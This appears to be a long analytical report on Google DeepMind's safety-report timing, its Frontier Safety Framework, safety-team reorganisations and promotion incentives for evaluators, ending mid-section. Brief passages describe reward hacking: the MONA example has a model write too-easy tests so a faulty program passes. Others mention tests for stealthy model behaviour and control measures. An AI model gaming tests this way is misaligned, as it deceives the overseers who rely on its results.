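*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the model's release with three promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than anything then available. The reports were to include the results of safety evaluations and adversarial tests. That October, it accepted a voluntary G7 code on reporting what advanced systems can and can't do. In Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. The Seoul text lets a company withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that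 a report was "forthcoming".

Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager", according to Fortune. Google said any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April, it added a 17-page document on specific evaluations. TIME reported that these showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, the day the model became generally available.

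Google published details of its Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluations 34 days after the public could first use the model, and the technical report after 84 days. Nothing was late if the count starts at general availability, which came two months after the first model card. None of the passages that critics cited set a deadline, so Google's reading, which counts from general availability, is possible. But people who used the model in April faced the same risks whether or not Google called it experimental, and Google's reading would let a company offer its strongest model to the public for months before it had to publish a report.

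Sixty British parliamentarians made a similar objection in August 2025, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) lists their requests. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the government bodies and independent groups that tested each model and say when they tested it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had checked the model. It told TIME that these included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research company Apollo Research.

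Google may have finished its tests before the 25 March release and been slow to write them up, or it may have run them in the five weeks before the report appeared. A report published that late could describe either, so the lawmakers' request for testing dates mattered as much as their request for a punctual report.

### Release and report dates since 2025

Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, gives a date for each recent card. The table compares these dates with the models' release dates. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it uses the date of the first card.

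| Model | First access | Model card | Days from access to card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 |
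| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | About 12 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 0 or 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (selected organizations), 13 October 2026 (public) | 13 October 2026 | 13 from first access, 0 from public release |

The list gives the date of each card's latest update, which can be much later than its first publication. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025. This doesn't weaken the result in the other rows, because a card that Google last updated on launch day must have existed by then.

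Google also no longer waited for general availability to publish its model card. It opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers on 13 October, but JC's *Google Cloud anuncia Disponibilidade Geral do Gemini 4 Argon para resolver tarefas* (2026) dates general availability on Google Cloud to 27 October. Under its 2025 reasoning, Google could have withheld the card for another two weeks.

Google published a separate report on severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google says the report accompanied the launch and explained why it considered the model safe to release. Google also named outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode, and said the UK AI Security Institute had early access. These disclosures cover much of what the parliamentarians had asked for three months earlier.

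Smaller models don't always get their own severe-risk report. For its frontier safety assessment, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't reached any of the company's critical levels, and argues that Flash is less capable. This is a sensible way to save work if Flash is weaker in every relevant respect.

According to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026), Google released three newer models in November 2026: Carbon on the 10th, Hydrogen on the 12th and Neon on the 18th. The latest entry on Google DeepMind's list is from 5 November, so the list can't show whether these models' cards were on time.

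### From evaluation to release

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's set of rules for severe risks from its most advanced models. The company published the first version in May 2024, ten months before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published the latest version of the framework, 3.1, in April 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. A model would reach one of the AI research levels if it could do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm.

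For a new frontier model, the process runs as follows:

1. Before the first external deployment, staff test how close the model is to each level. They call these tests early warning evaluations.
2. If the model passes an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before it reaches a critical level, they analyse the risk and plan a response.
3. If it has reached a level, they add safeguards, try to defeat them, and estimate the remaining risk. For a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough to release.
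4. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Only then can the release go ahead.

If the tests show that a model hasn't reached any level, Google treats its severe risks as acceptable without carrying out steps 3 and 4. That judgment therefore depends heavily on the quality of the first tests.

This is stricter than the mostly voluntary reviews that employees described when Google launched Bard, but Google's own judgement still determines most of the outcome. The framework doesn't identify the governance function, and its governance section is a single paragraph. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls that section thin and criticizes the lack of external accountability.

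When staff estimate the remaining risk of misuse, they may also consider what other companies' models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google's release adds less danger. This reasoning is fair for any single launch, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the others.

Later versions of a model need a full assessment only if their abilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier judgement. That matters for the Flash models, because Google built 3.6 on 3.5, 3.7 on 3.6 and 3.8 on 3.7. Suppose a gain of 10 points on some test would require a new assessment, and each version gains 4. No version would ever need one if Google compared it only with the version before. But the framework compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so the third version, with a total gain of 12 points,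 would need its own. (These numbers are invented, and Google decides for itself which gains matter.)

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its annual account of responsible AI, gives some more detail about who approves launches. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. Products that use the models go through separate reviews, with help from the company's launch-approval system and central risk experts. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board advises on long-term risks. In its description of the Launch Review forum, Google doesn't name the members or say whether they have ever delayed or refused a release.

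### The delays of Gemini 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

In May 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. Google missed that deadline and another in mid-July. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, counted three missed deadlines by August. Google eventually shelved the model and released Argon instead.

The people who explained this delay blamed the model's performance. Three Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to prioritize coding. The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that Google was months behind schedule because it was working on the model's coding. In *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, Shao (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded several candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash. Changing a Pro model also takes more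 computing power, so fewer teams can experiment at once. A Google spokesperson said in August that 3.5 Pro was in testing and that the company needed to improve at coding. Some of that testing may have concerned safety, but there is no evidence that a safety result delayed the release.

Google did give a security reason for restricting access to Argon. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". At first, only "trusted cyber defenders" could use it, according to Blaze Media's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026). They got access through Fairwind, which gives governments, healthcare providers and other important organizations early use of advanced models. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, this lets them build better defences before attackers have the same tools. In July, Google had given a similar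 reason for limiting a specialized cybersecurity model to governments and trusted partners.

Defenders had a head start of 13 days. Whether that was enough depends on how quickly they can act. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* claims that the company's tools produce tested repairs in minutes rather than weeks, but a hospital still has to install them without interrupting its services. Google was also in a hurry to release the model. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the public release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a leadership shake-up.

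Restricted access also complicates the timing. Under the framework, Google can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. It is unclear from the dates whether Google used this exception for Argon or had already finished the assessment. But the dates show that "first external deployment" and "public release" can be different days, the ambiguity the parliamentarians wanted to remove.

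Google's own staff use a model earlier still. By the time Argon reached Google Cloud customers, engineers had already used it to restructure hundreds of files in Chromium, the code on which the Chrome browser is based. If a model reaches one of the framework's levels for AI research or for undermining human control, Google must review the safeguards for high-risk internal deployments as well as external ones. For misuse, the framework requires this review only before external deployment. A card published on launch day may therefore appear weeks after the model began changing important software.

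### Safety work on the launch calendar

A model card or framework report gives safety evaluators the kind of visible result that engineers got from launches under Perf. The evaluators have a deadline and produce a document others can read, and a manager can't easily postpone their work until after the release. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, though Google had started publishing cards on launch day before that.

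Thresholds fixed in advance strengthen the evaluators' position. If a model falls short, they don't have to persuade anyone that the threshold is reasonable while a product team waits. According to the Gemini 3 Flash model card, expert teams had set "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which the model met. The fairness threshold for Bard was less firm.

The disadvantage is that the launch schedule then limits how much time evaluators have. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash 63 days after 3.5 Flash, 3.7 about 23 days after that, and 3.8 about 20 days later. If a thorough test of some new danger takes six weeks, evaluators could have finished one between the releases of 3.5 and 3.6, but not between the later releases. For 3.7 and 3.8, they would have had to start on an earlier version, use a shorter test or rely on old results. Google could still have published a model card on time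 in any of these cases.

Google may not publish a safety report for a model if it cancels the launch. Its list of model cards has none for Gemini 3.5 Pro. If evaluators tested the candidates that Google discarded, their work may have helped the company, but it didn't lead to a public document about the model. Google also removed a launched model, Argon, from the Gemini app on 18 November, 36 days after opening it to the public, so anything evaluators learned about it after its removal would have been less useful to the app's users.

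Some safety work is not tied to a launch. A researcher might spend two years studying how to detect deception in AI systems without contributing a paragraph to any model card. Staff who monitor released models for misuse do most of their work after the card is published. If managers mainly notice contributions that appear in a report, these people are in much the same position as Lynch was with his data pipeline.

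Anyone can count the days between a launch and a report, but it is much harder to judge how thorough the tests were. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model therefore suggests that a company that rewards punctuality will probably get punctual reports, possibly at the expense of thoroughness. The zeros in the table are good evidence that Google fixed the delay, but someone would have to compare the tests themselves to know whether its evaluations improved.

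### Competition as a cause of the delay

The delay in 2025 resembles what critics of promotion-driven development would expect, since the model launched on time while the less visible work was weeks behind. But the people who complained about the Gemini 2.5 Pro report blamed competition, and none of them linked it to promotions. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first and best. Bankston thought they were releasing models too quickly in a "competitive rush to dominate the field".

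In early 2025, OpenAI also published the safety report for its Deep Research model weeks after first releasing it. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this wasn't a frontier model. Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. Both companies have their own promotion rules but compete in the same market as Google, so competition is a simpler explanation than Google's promotion culture for the three companies' similar safety reporting. Politics may also have contributed, since the new American administration had made clear that it would regulate AI more lightly.

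Google's leaders were openly asking for speed. According to press reports in late February 2025, a month before the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, co-founder Sergey Brin told Gemini staff in a memo that 60 hours a week was the most productive amount of work. He also complained that Google kept building "nanny products" with too many filters. He didn't ask anyone to postpone a safety report, but staff who had to choose between finishing a model and finishing its documentation would have known that he cared more about the model.

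The pressure hadn't eased by 2026. Shao describes another memo from that year in which Brin urged staff to close the gap with rivals in AI agents and to turn Google's models into "primary developers" of code. One engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks for a long time because it felt like Google had to catch up. Yet the cards from that year were on time, so competition doesn't make late reports inevitable. A company in a hurry can still treat the report as part of the launch, especially after journalists and 60 parliamentarians have complained about a missing one.

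Promotion incentives might have played a smaller part, for example if researchers preferred improving Gemini 2.5 Pro to documenting it because they expected more credit for improvements. The publication dates can't confirm or exclude this. But Google used GRAD both in March 2025, when its safety report was late, and in November 2025, when it published the report with the model. The replacement of the old promotion committees three years earlier therefore doesn't explain why Google became more punctual in those eight months.

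## Who reviews Google DeepMind's safety staff

Google DeepMind now publishes its safety reports on time, but that doesn't show whether the people who ran the tests benefited. Under GRAD, their ratings and promotions would depend mainly on their managers, but it is unclear whether the laboratory uses that system. The best guide to who judges its safety staff is therefore the chain of executives above them, which Google has changed several times since 2023. In August 2026, Google gave DeepMind a new head, and later that month it told staff that a safety team of about 90 people would move from the laboratory to the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

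### DeepMind's own review process

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026), but kept it apart from Google Brain, its other AI research group, until 2023. In those years DeepMind had some institutions of its own, including an ethics unit that co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set up to study AI's effects on the world. How it rated and promoted people is unclear. Lynch and the other critics of Perf worked elsewhere in Google, so their complaints may not apply to DeepMind's safety staff before 2023.

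It is also unclear whether DeepMind adopted GRAD after merging with Brain. Google tells job applicants that its personnel team developed GRAD with leaders across the company worldwide, but it doesn't mention DeepMind. There is a practical reason to think DeepMind did adopt it, since Brain's researchers had already spent almost a year under GRAD. If each group had kept its own process, two engineers on the same Gemini team could have had different rating scales and promotion dates, and their managers would have struggled to compare them. Still, engineers told Nolan in August 2026 that DeepMind was only then losing some of its separation from Alphabet, so it may have kept its own personnel rules for longer than expected.

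If GRAD does apply, reviews are mainly the direct manager's job, so Hassabis never rated an ordinary safety researcher, and his successor doesn't either. Executives above that manager influence reviews less directly, by setting the unit's goals, dividing up its staff and computing power, and judging the managers, who then have a reason to value what their superiors value. The same would probably be true under most other review systems.

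DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects rather than employees. As of March 2026, Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, chaired it, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. A researcher could presumably cite the council's decision on a project in a promotion case, but the council doesn't decide promotions.

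### Bringing safety staff closer to the models

Google combined DeepMind and Brain in April 2023 under Hassabis. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, moved out of management, according to Fortune (2023). Google said the new unit would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". But its responsible-AI teams stayed in Google Research, which James Manyika oversaw. So for the next year, the people who studied the fairness of Google's models worked under a different executive from those who built the most advanced ones.

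Google also broke up the group that had reviewed Bard. Jen Gennai, who had overruled her own reviewers' conclusion that the chatbot wasn't ready, stepped down as director of responsible innovation. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the company moved 90 per cent of her team of about 30 to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and belongs to the global affairs division. Google had made this move by early 2024, and the DeepMind team was told to join the same division in 2026.

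In April 2024, Google moved other safety staff in the opposite direction, into DeepMind. Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said the move would clarify responsibilities and improve feedback between models, products and users. He also said Google was investing more in AI testing at Trust and Safety and standardizing launch requirements for AI features.

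Ethics workers elsewhere had complained that product teams consulted them too late, and the move to DeepMind addressed that weakness. Someone inside the laboratory is more likely to hear about a model while its design can still change. Their manager is also more likely to know the engineers who used their advice, and can quote those engineers in a promotion packet.

But it also put safety staff under the executive responsible for Gemini. Later in 2024, Google moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind, and its head, Sissie Hsiao, began reporting to Hassabis, according to Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*. Pichai hoped this would speed up the release of new models in the app. Hassabis was now in charge of the models, the main app that used them, and many of the people who looked for faults in both. He could quickly settle a disagreement between testers and developers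 over a launch date, but no executive of equal rank outside the laboratory had the job of taking the testers' side.

### Kavukcuoglu's promotion

Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day on 5 August 2026 to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai, and Google abolished the separate title of chief executive. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Neither mentioned the safety teams, although "frontier research" may include some of those teams.

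In his own message, Kavukcuoglu wrote that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly hadn't changed, but that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap and that the laboratory had to operate with "velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. The Financial Times reported that the reshuffle aimed to turn a scientific research culture into a business built on AI products, according to Insider.gr's *Google*. Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to California the year before and worked alongside Sergey Brin, who had complained in 2025 about products with too many filters.

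These messages came after Google had missed three deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro, when any new head would probably have promised faster releases. They are therefore weak evidence of how Kavukcuoglu treats safety work in practice. Under his leadership, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected defenders before the public and had a model card ready for the public release. The messages do show that releases are a large part of what Pichai expects from him.

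The change may also have been smaller than it looked, because some safety managers may already have been answering to Kavukcuoglu before August. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, and Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". Google denied that power was shifting from London to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

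Dean left the company at the same time. He and Hassabis were both famous researchers whom staff could approach when they disagreed with management. Alex Turner, who spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, tried to enlist Dean's help in opposing Google's contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. His effort failed, and he resigned in June. Turner's dispute was about a contract, not his reviews, and Dean's support might not have changed the outcome. But safety researchers who fall out with their managers can no longer turn to Dean within the company, and Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory.

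Fear of retaliation can also discourage employees from reporting problems. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over military work, told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of harming their careers if they spoke out, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Liguori didn't work in safety, and she was describing public criticism of the company's direction. But if her colleagues are also afraid to criticize internally, that matters especially for evaluators, whose job includes telling powerful people that a model has failed a test.

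### The transfer of the responsibility team

Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026) summarizes a report by Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who obtained the internal email about the transfer. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) puts the move in early September, as part of a wider reorganization. Both accounts date from late August, so they don't show whether Google carried out the transfer as planned.

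Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. They also worried they would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but the company turned them down. Google's reason for the transfer was that its responsibility teams could do more for safety across its models and products if they worked more closely together.

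The worry about access is understandable, because an evaluator needs to know which version of a model Google plans to release, what tools the model can use, and what has changed since the last test. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash about 20 days after 3.7. If a team outside DeepMind had to wait a week for permission to use a new version, it would lose about a third of that time. Google could avoid such delays by giving the team the same access as before. But it would be harder to ensure that evaluators still learn things informally, for example by hearing over lunch that a colleague is training a model on biology papers.

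The transfer would make the team more independent of the developers but less independent of global affairs. At DeepMind, the testers ultimately worked for the same person as the developers they could delay. The transfer would address that conflict by having somebody outside the delayed team judge the testers. In global affairs, however, they would work for the people who present Google's position to governments. Those people would also find a worrying test result inconvenient if Google were telling legislators that its models posed little biological risk.

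Google's two explanations are difficult to reconcile. It moved safety staff into DeepMind in 2024 to bring them closer to the models, then planned in 2026 to move safety staff out to bring them closer to each other. Both aims are useful, and the needs of a company with dozens of AI products may have changed in two years. It is unclear how many of the 90 came from Google Research in 2024, but any who did would have worked under Manyika, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and the head of global affairs within about two and a half years.

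When a whole team moves, the effect on each member's next review may be modest at first, because direct managers usually move too and the person who writes the promotion packet may not change. But the other members of the committee could change. At DeepMind, they would include managers of researchers and model developers, who can tell a clever test from a routine one but may rank both below an improvement to Gemini. In global affairs, they might be managers from Trust and Safety, who are used to judging work meant to prevent harm. Review by those managers would resemble the separate standards Google gave its site reliability engineers. Managers whose staff mostly write policy papers would be less suited to judging a new biological evaluation.

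The staff who asked to stay may have had such consequences in mind, or they may have preferred research. Either way, their requests suggest that they saw a difference between the two places. Research scientists who depend on publications for promotion could have the most to lose if their new managers are less interested in publishing.

### The teams that stayed

The 90 people due to leave were only part of DeepMind's safety staff. Observer reported in September that Shane Legg, the laboratory's chief AGI scientist, leads its technical AGI safety teams. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Rohin Shah heads the AGI Safety and Alignment team, according to *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*, a profile by the research group FAR.AI.

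Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, part of an independent survey of AI safety research, lists the technical teams as they stood in about April 2026:

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check |
| Interpretability | Studying what happens inside a model as it works |
| ASAT engineering | Automating parts of alignment research |
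| Causal Incentives Working Group | Analysing what an AI system has an incentive to do |
| Frontier Safety Risk Assessment | Evaluations, threat models and the Frontier Safety Framework |
| Mitigations | Banning abusive accounts, training models to refuse harmful requests and making safeguards harder to evade |
| Loss of Control | Testing whether models are aligned and limiting what a misaligned one could do |

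The list predates the transfer and includes Turner among the researchers, though he has since resigned. It doesn't include the responsibility team as a separate unit. The division of work between that team and the risk-assessment team is least clear for dangerous capabilities. The risk-assessment team is responsible for evaluations and the framework, but the responsibility team was testing for weapons risks, which the framework also covers. If only the responsibility team moved, a single report on a new model would need work from two divisions.

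Shared work like this is hard to reward fairly. Suppose a tester in global affairs finds that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, and an engineer in DeepMind's mitigations team trains it to refuse. The engineer's manager can see the repair, but the tester's manager may hear only that the model passed in the end. Unless somebody at DeepMind tells the tester's manager what happened, the tester could get less credit than the engineer. If both worked for the same laboratory, their managers would be more likely to sit on the same committees or at least know each other.

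Legg's position gives the remaining teams some protection from the release schedule. He is a founder, and besides safety he works on recruitment and long-term planning for AGI. In September 2026, he also became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which he leads with Manyika and Hassabis. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, DeepMind Launch Institute To Examine Artificial General Intelligence, Says Report* describes it as a forum on how AGI could affect society. One of its first publications was about transparency in models' reasoning, which DeepMind's safety researchers also study. But with this many duties, Legg can't know every researcher's daily work, so for most of them the opinion of a team leader such as Shah, or of a manager below him, will matter more.

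It is unclear whether Legg answers to Kavukcuoglu. If he does, the teams that stayed would still depend on an executive whose main task is to deliver Gemini, even if their nearest manager cares deeply about safety.

### Release goals and policy goals

Comparing the two reporting lines requires some inference, because the evidence covers what the executives are responsible for, not how Pichai rates them. It seems reasonable to assume that he judges the head of DeepMind largely on model releases, and the head of global affairs largely on relations with governments and the public. Each would then have a reason to support some safety work and neglect the rest:

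| Safety work | Executive judged on releases | Executive judged on public policy |
|---|---|---|
| Repair that makes a model more reliable for users | Strong interest | Some interest |
| Test that could delay a launch | Reason to resist | Less reason to resist |
| Test that a regulator has asked for | Interest if the launch depends on it | Strong interest |
| Finding that contradicts Google's public position | Interest if it affects the model | Reason to keep it quiet |
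| Research on a danger that may be ten years away | Little interest | Little interest, unless governments are worried about it |

Suppose that evaluators want another two weeks to test a model for biological risks. With the delay, the release executive would lose 10 points against their annual goals and the policy executive only 1. The test would remove a 5 per cent chance of a public scandal, in which the release executive would lose 20 points and the policy executive 100. The release executive therefore has a reason to refuse, because they would lose 10 points to avoid an average loss of 1, while the policy executive has a reason to agree, because they would lose 1 point to avoid an average loss of 5.

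Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that the test will reveal something Google would have to disclose to a regulator, and that the policy executive would lose 30 points from the disclosure. This adds 6 points to the expected loss, bringing it to 7, and the policy executive no longer wants the test either. (All these numbers are invented.) Both executives give some weight to safety, but they count only the part of the harm that affects their own goals, which may be much smaller than the harm to the public.

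Real executives have other motives, including conscience and the law. Pichai, who answers for both releases and public policy, can also overrule any of them. The Frontier Safety Framework requires certain tests before external deployment, no matter who the testers work for. The reporting line should therefore matter most for work that no rule requires, such as looking for a danger the framework doesn't list or repeating a test that gave a reassuring but doubtful result.

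A direct manager who values such work can soften the effect of either reporting line, but managers also want good ratings. A manager who spends the team's time on tests their executive didn't ask for takes a risk on the team's behalf, and may not be able to do so every year.

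## Which safety work supports a promotion case

DeepMind's safety staff write papers, add safeguards to Gemini, test models and advise on releases. How much each task helps them win promotion depends partly on how much of it their managers and committees can see. Several of the researchers have talked publicly about their work, and although they were discussing research, hiring and influence rather than promotion, their comments help show which tasks are hard to see.

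### What safety researchers say about their work

Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI Safety and Alignment team, discussed hiring with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours in December 2025. He said that over the previous year or two, his team had come to need people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. He probably values the same kind of work in his current staff.

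Making Gemini safer is difficult because many teams depend on it. Shah estimated that the model has to meet about 100 requirements, such as running fast and speaking several languages, and a change that makes it safer may unexpectedly make it worse at something else. DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shah, summarized the main constraint as implementing ideas rather than coming up with them. An engineer might spend months making sure that a safeguard does no damage elsewhere, and other teams won't notice the work if it succeeds.

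Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that a few senior people, including Shah, deal with the rest of the organization on safety. He said most of the others influence it by doing good research that supports those senior people. Executives could therefore change a decision because of a junior researcher's experiment without learning who ran it.

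In early 2025, most members of the alignment team could choose their own projects if they persuaded Shah that the work could plausibly make AI safer and found enough colleagues to help. Staff who worked on frontier safety, including dangerous-capability tests, more often received assignments. An alignment researcher could in principle do as Lynch did and choose whatever would look best in a promotion case, but having to persuade Shah makes that harder.

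Internal advocacy may leave a researcher with less to show than research or testing does. During his campaign against the Pentagon contract, Alex Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for limits on military uses of AI. By his account, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but he never received their assessment. Turner hadn't expected any credit even if Google adopted the proposal. This work was outside his research job, so it is weak evidence of how DeepMind treats someone who reports a fault in a model.

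### The 2025 limits on publication

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The changes particularly affected papers that could expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

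Safety researchers have reason to worry about both criteria, because they often look for weaknesses in products, and a better way of training a model to behave well may be commercially valuable. Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google in 2020 was also over a paper, on the risks of language models.

A published paper lets strangers judge a researcher's work. Nanda called a paper a "portable credential" because laboratories care about good work wherever the author did it. He was talking about hiring, and an embargo probably harms a researcher's prospects elsewhere more than a promotion case at Google, where committees could read the paper before publication. But if a researcher finishes a paper in January and can't publish it until July, a committee that meets in March has to judge it without citations or criticism from outside specialists. If a rival publishes the same idea in May, the researcher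 also loses public credit for having been first.

Shah said there was a substantial lag between when a new safety test is good enough to inform a decision and when it is stable enough for a paper. If that lag is eight months and an embargo adds six, at least two promotion rounds will pass before outsiders can read about the test.

The safety team still published under the rules. Shah mentioned a December 2025 paper on measuring progress across many AI models, which his team produced with the research group Epoch. By then DeepMind had also published its tests of whether models can act stealthily and understand their own situation.

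Nolan reports that the data company Zeki found DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers thought the publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive, but staff also blamed low morale and rivals' offers of cash and shares. The analysis covers researchers and engineers in general, not just safety staff.

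### Five invented cases

The following cases are invented, though some use details from real projects. In each case, one of Google's old promotion committees reviews the work first, and then a committee under GRAD reviews it, so that the two systems can be compared. DeepMind may never have used either system.

### A paper on a new method

DeepMind's MONA method stops models from cheating in training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for good results and learns to repeat whatever earned them. A model that has to write tests for a program and then the program itself may learn to write tests that are too easy, because a bad program will then pass. MONA rewards the two steps separately. An overseer judges how useful the tests are likely to be, and the model gets no extra reward for them when the program passes later. This works even if the overseer would never have noticed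 the cheating. But the model may also fail to learn brilliant strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

A committee under Google's old promotion system could have assessed a paper like MONA fairly easily, because its members could read it and colleagues could explain who had done what. The experiments would show that the method worked in a test setting, but not that it had made Gemini any safer. Shah thought it only plausible that companies would use MONA in their most advanced models.

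Under GRAD, the manager could tell the committee whether anyone had adopted the method, which would help an author whose work was in use but had few citations. Shah thinks DeepMind's safety papers get less attention than they might because his team has mostly been in London, away from the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers spread ideas by word of mouth. But a manager who mainly wants people to land improvements might rank an unused method below a small fix. The paper is unlikely to delay a release, so the manager has little reason to resent it.

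### A safeguard in Gemini

Suppose an engineer builds a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. Nanda says the people who decide what goes into Gemini consider whether a technique solves a problem they care about, how much it harms performance, how much it costs to run, and how hard it is to add. A filter that reads only the model's text is much easier to add than a change to the model's inner workings, because such a change could affect every other team that uses the same code.

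A safety filter can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. In an invented example, Gemini receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. The filter catches 90 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the others. It stops 900 malicious requests a day but also blocks about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmless. If an engineer reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.001 per cent, the filter would block only about 1,000 harmless requests a day. That improvement could matter more to Google than catching another 50 malicious requests, but a promotion packet that included only the 90 per cent catch rate would leave it out.

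With both figures and a launch date, the engineer would have had a strong case under Perf. The main risk is that the committee would have found the work too simple. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", small classifiers that detect signs of trouble inside a model, and described them as boring but effective. A committee like Lynch's first one might have doubted that an engineer who chose a probe over a more elaborate method could handle technical complexity. Under GRAD, the manager could explain that the simple method was the right one and that the hard part was getting several teams to accept it.

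This work also helps a manager whose goals include a better product. Nanda argues that safety work that doesn't improve a model's abilities at all is probably bad, because the purpose of safety work is to make models do what people want. He exempts evaluations, which are useful in another way. If managers share his view but forget this exception, safety staff have a reason to prefer safeguards that customers will appreciate.

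### A test that finds no danger

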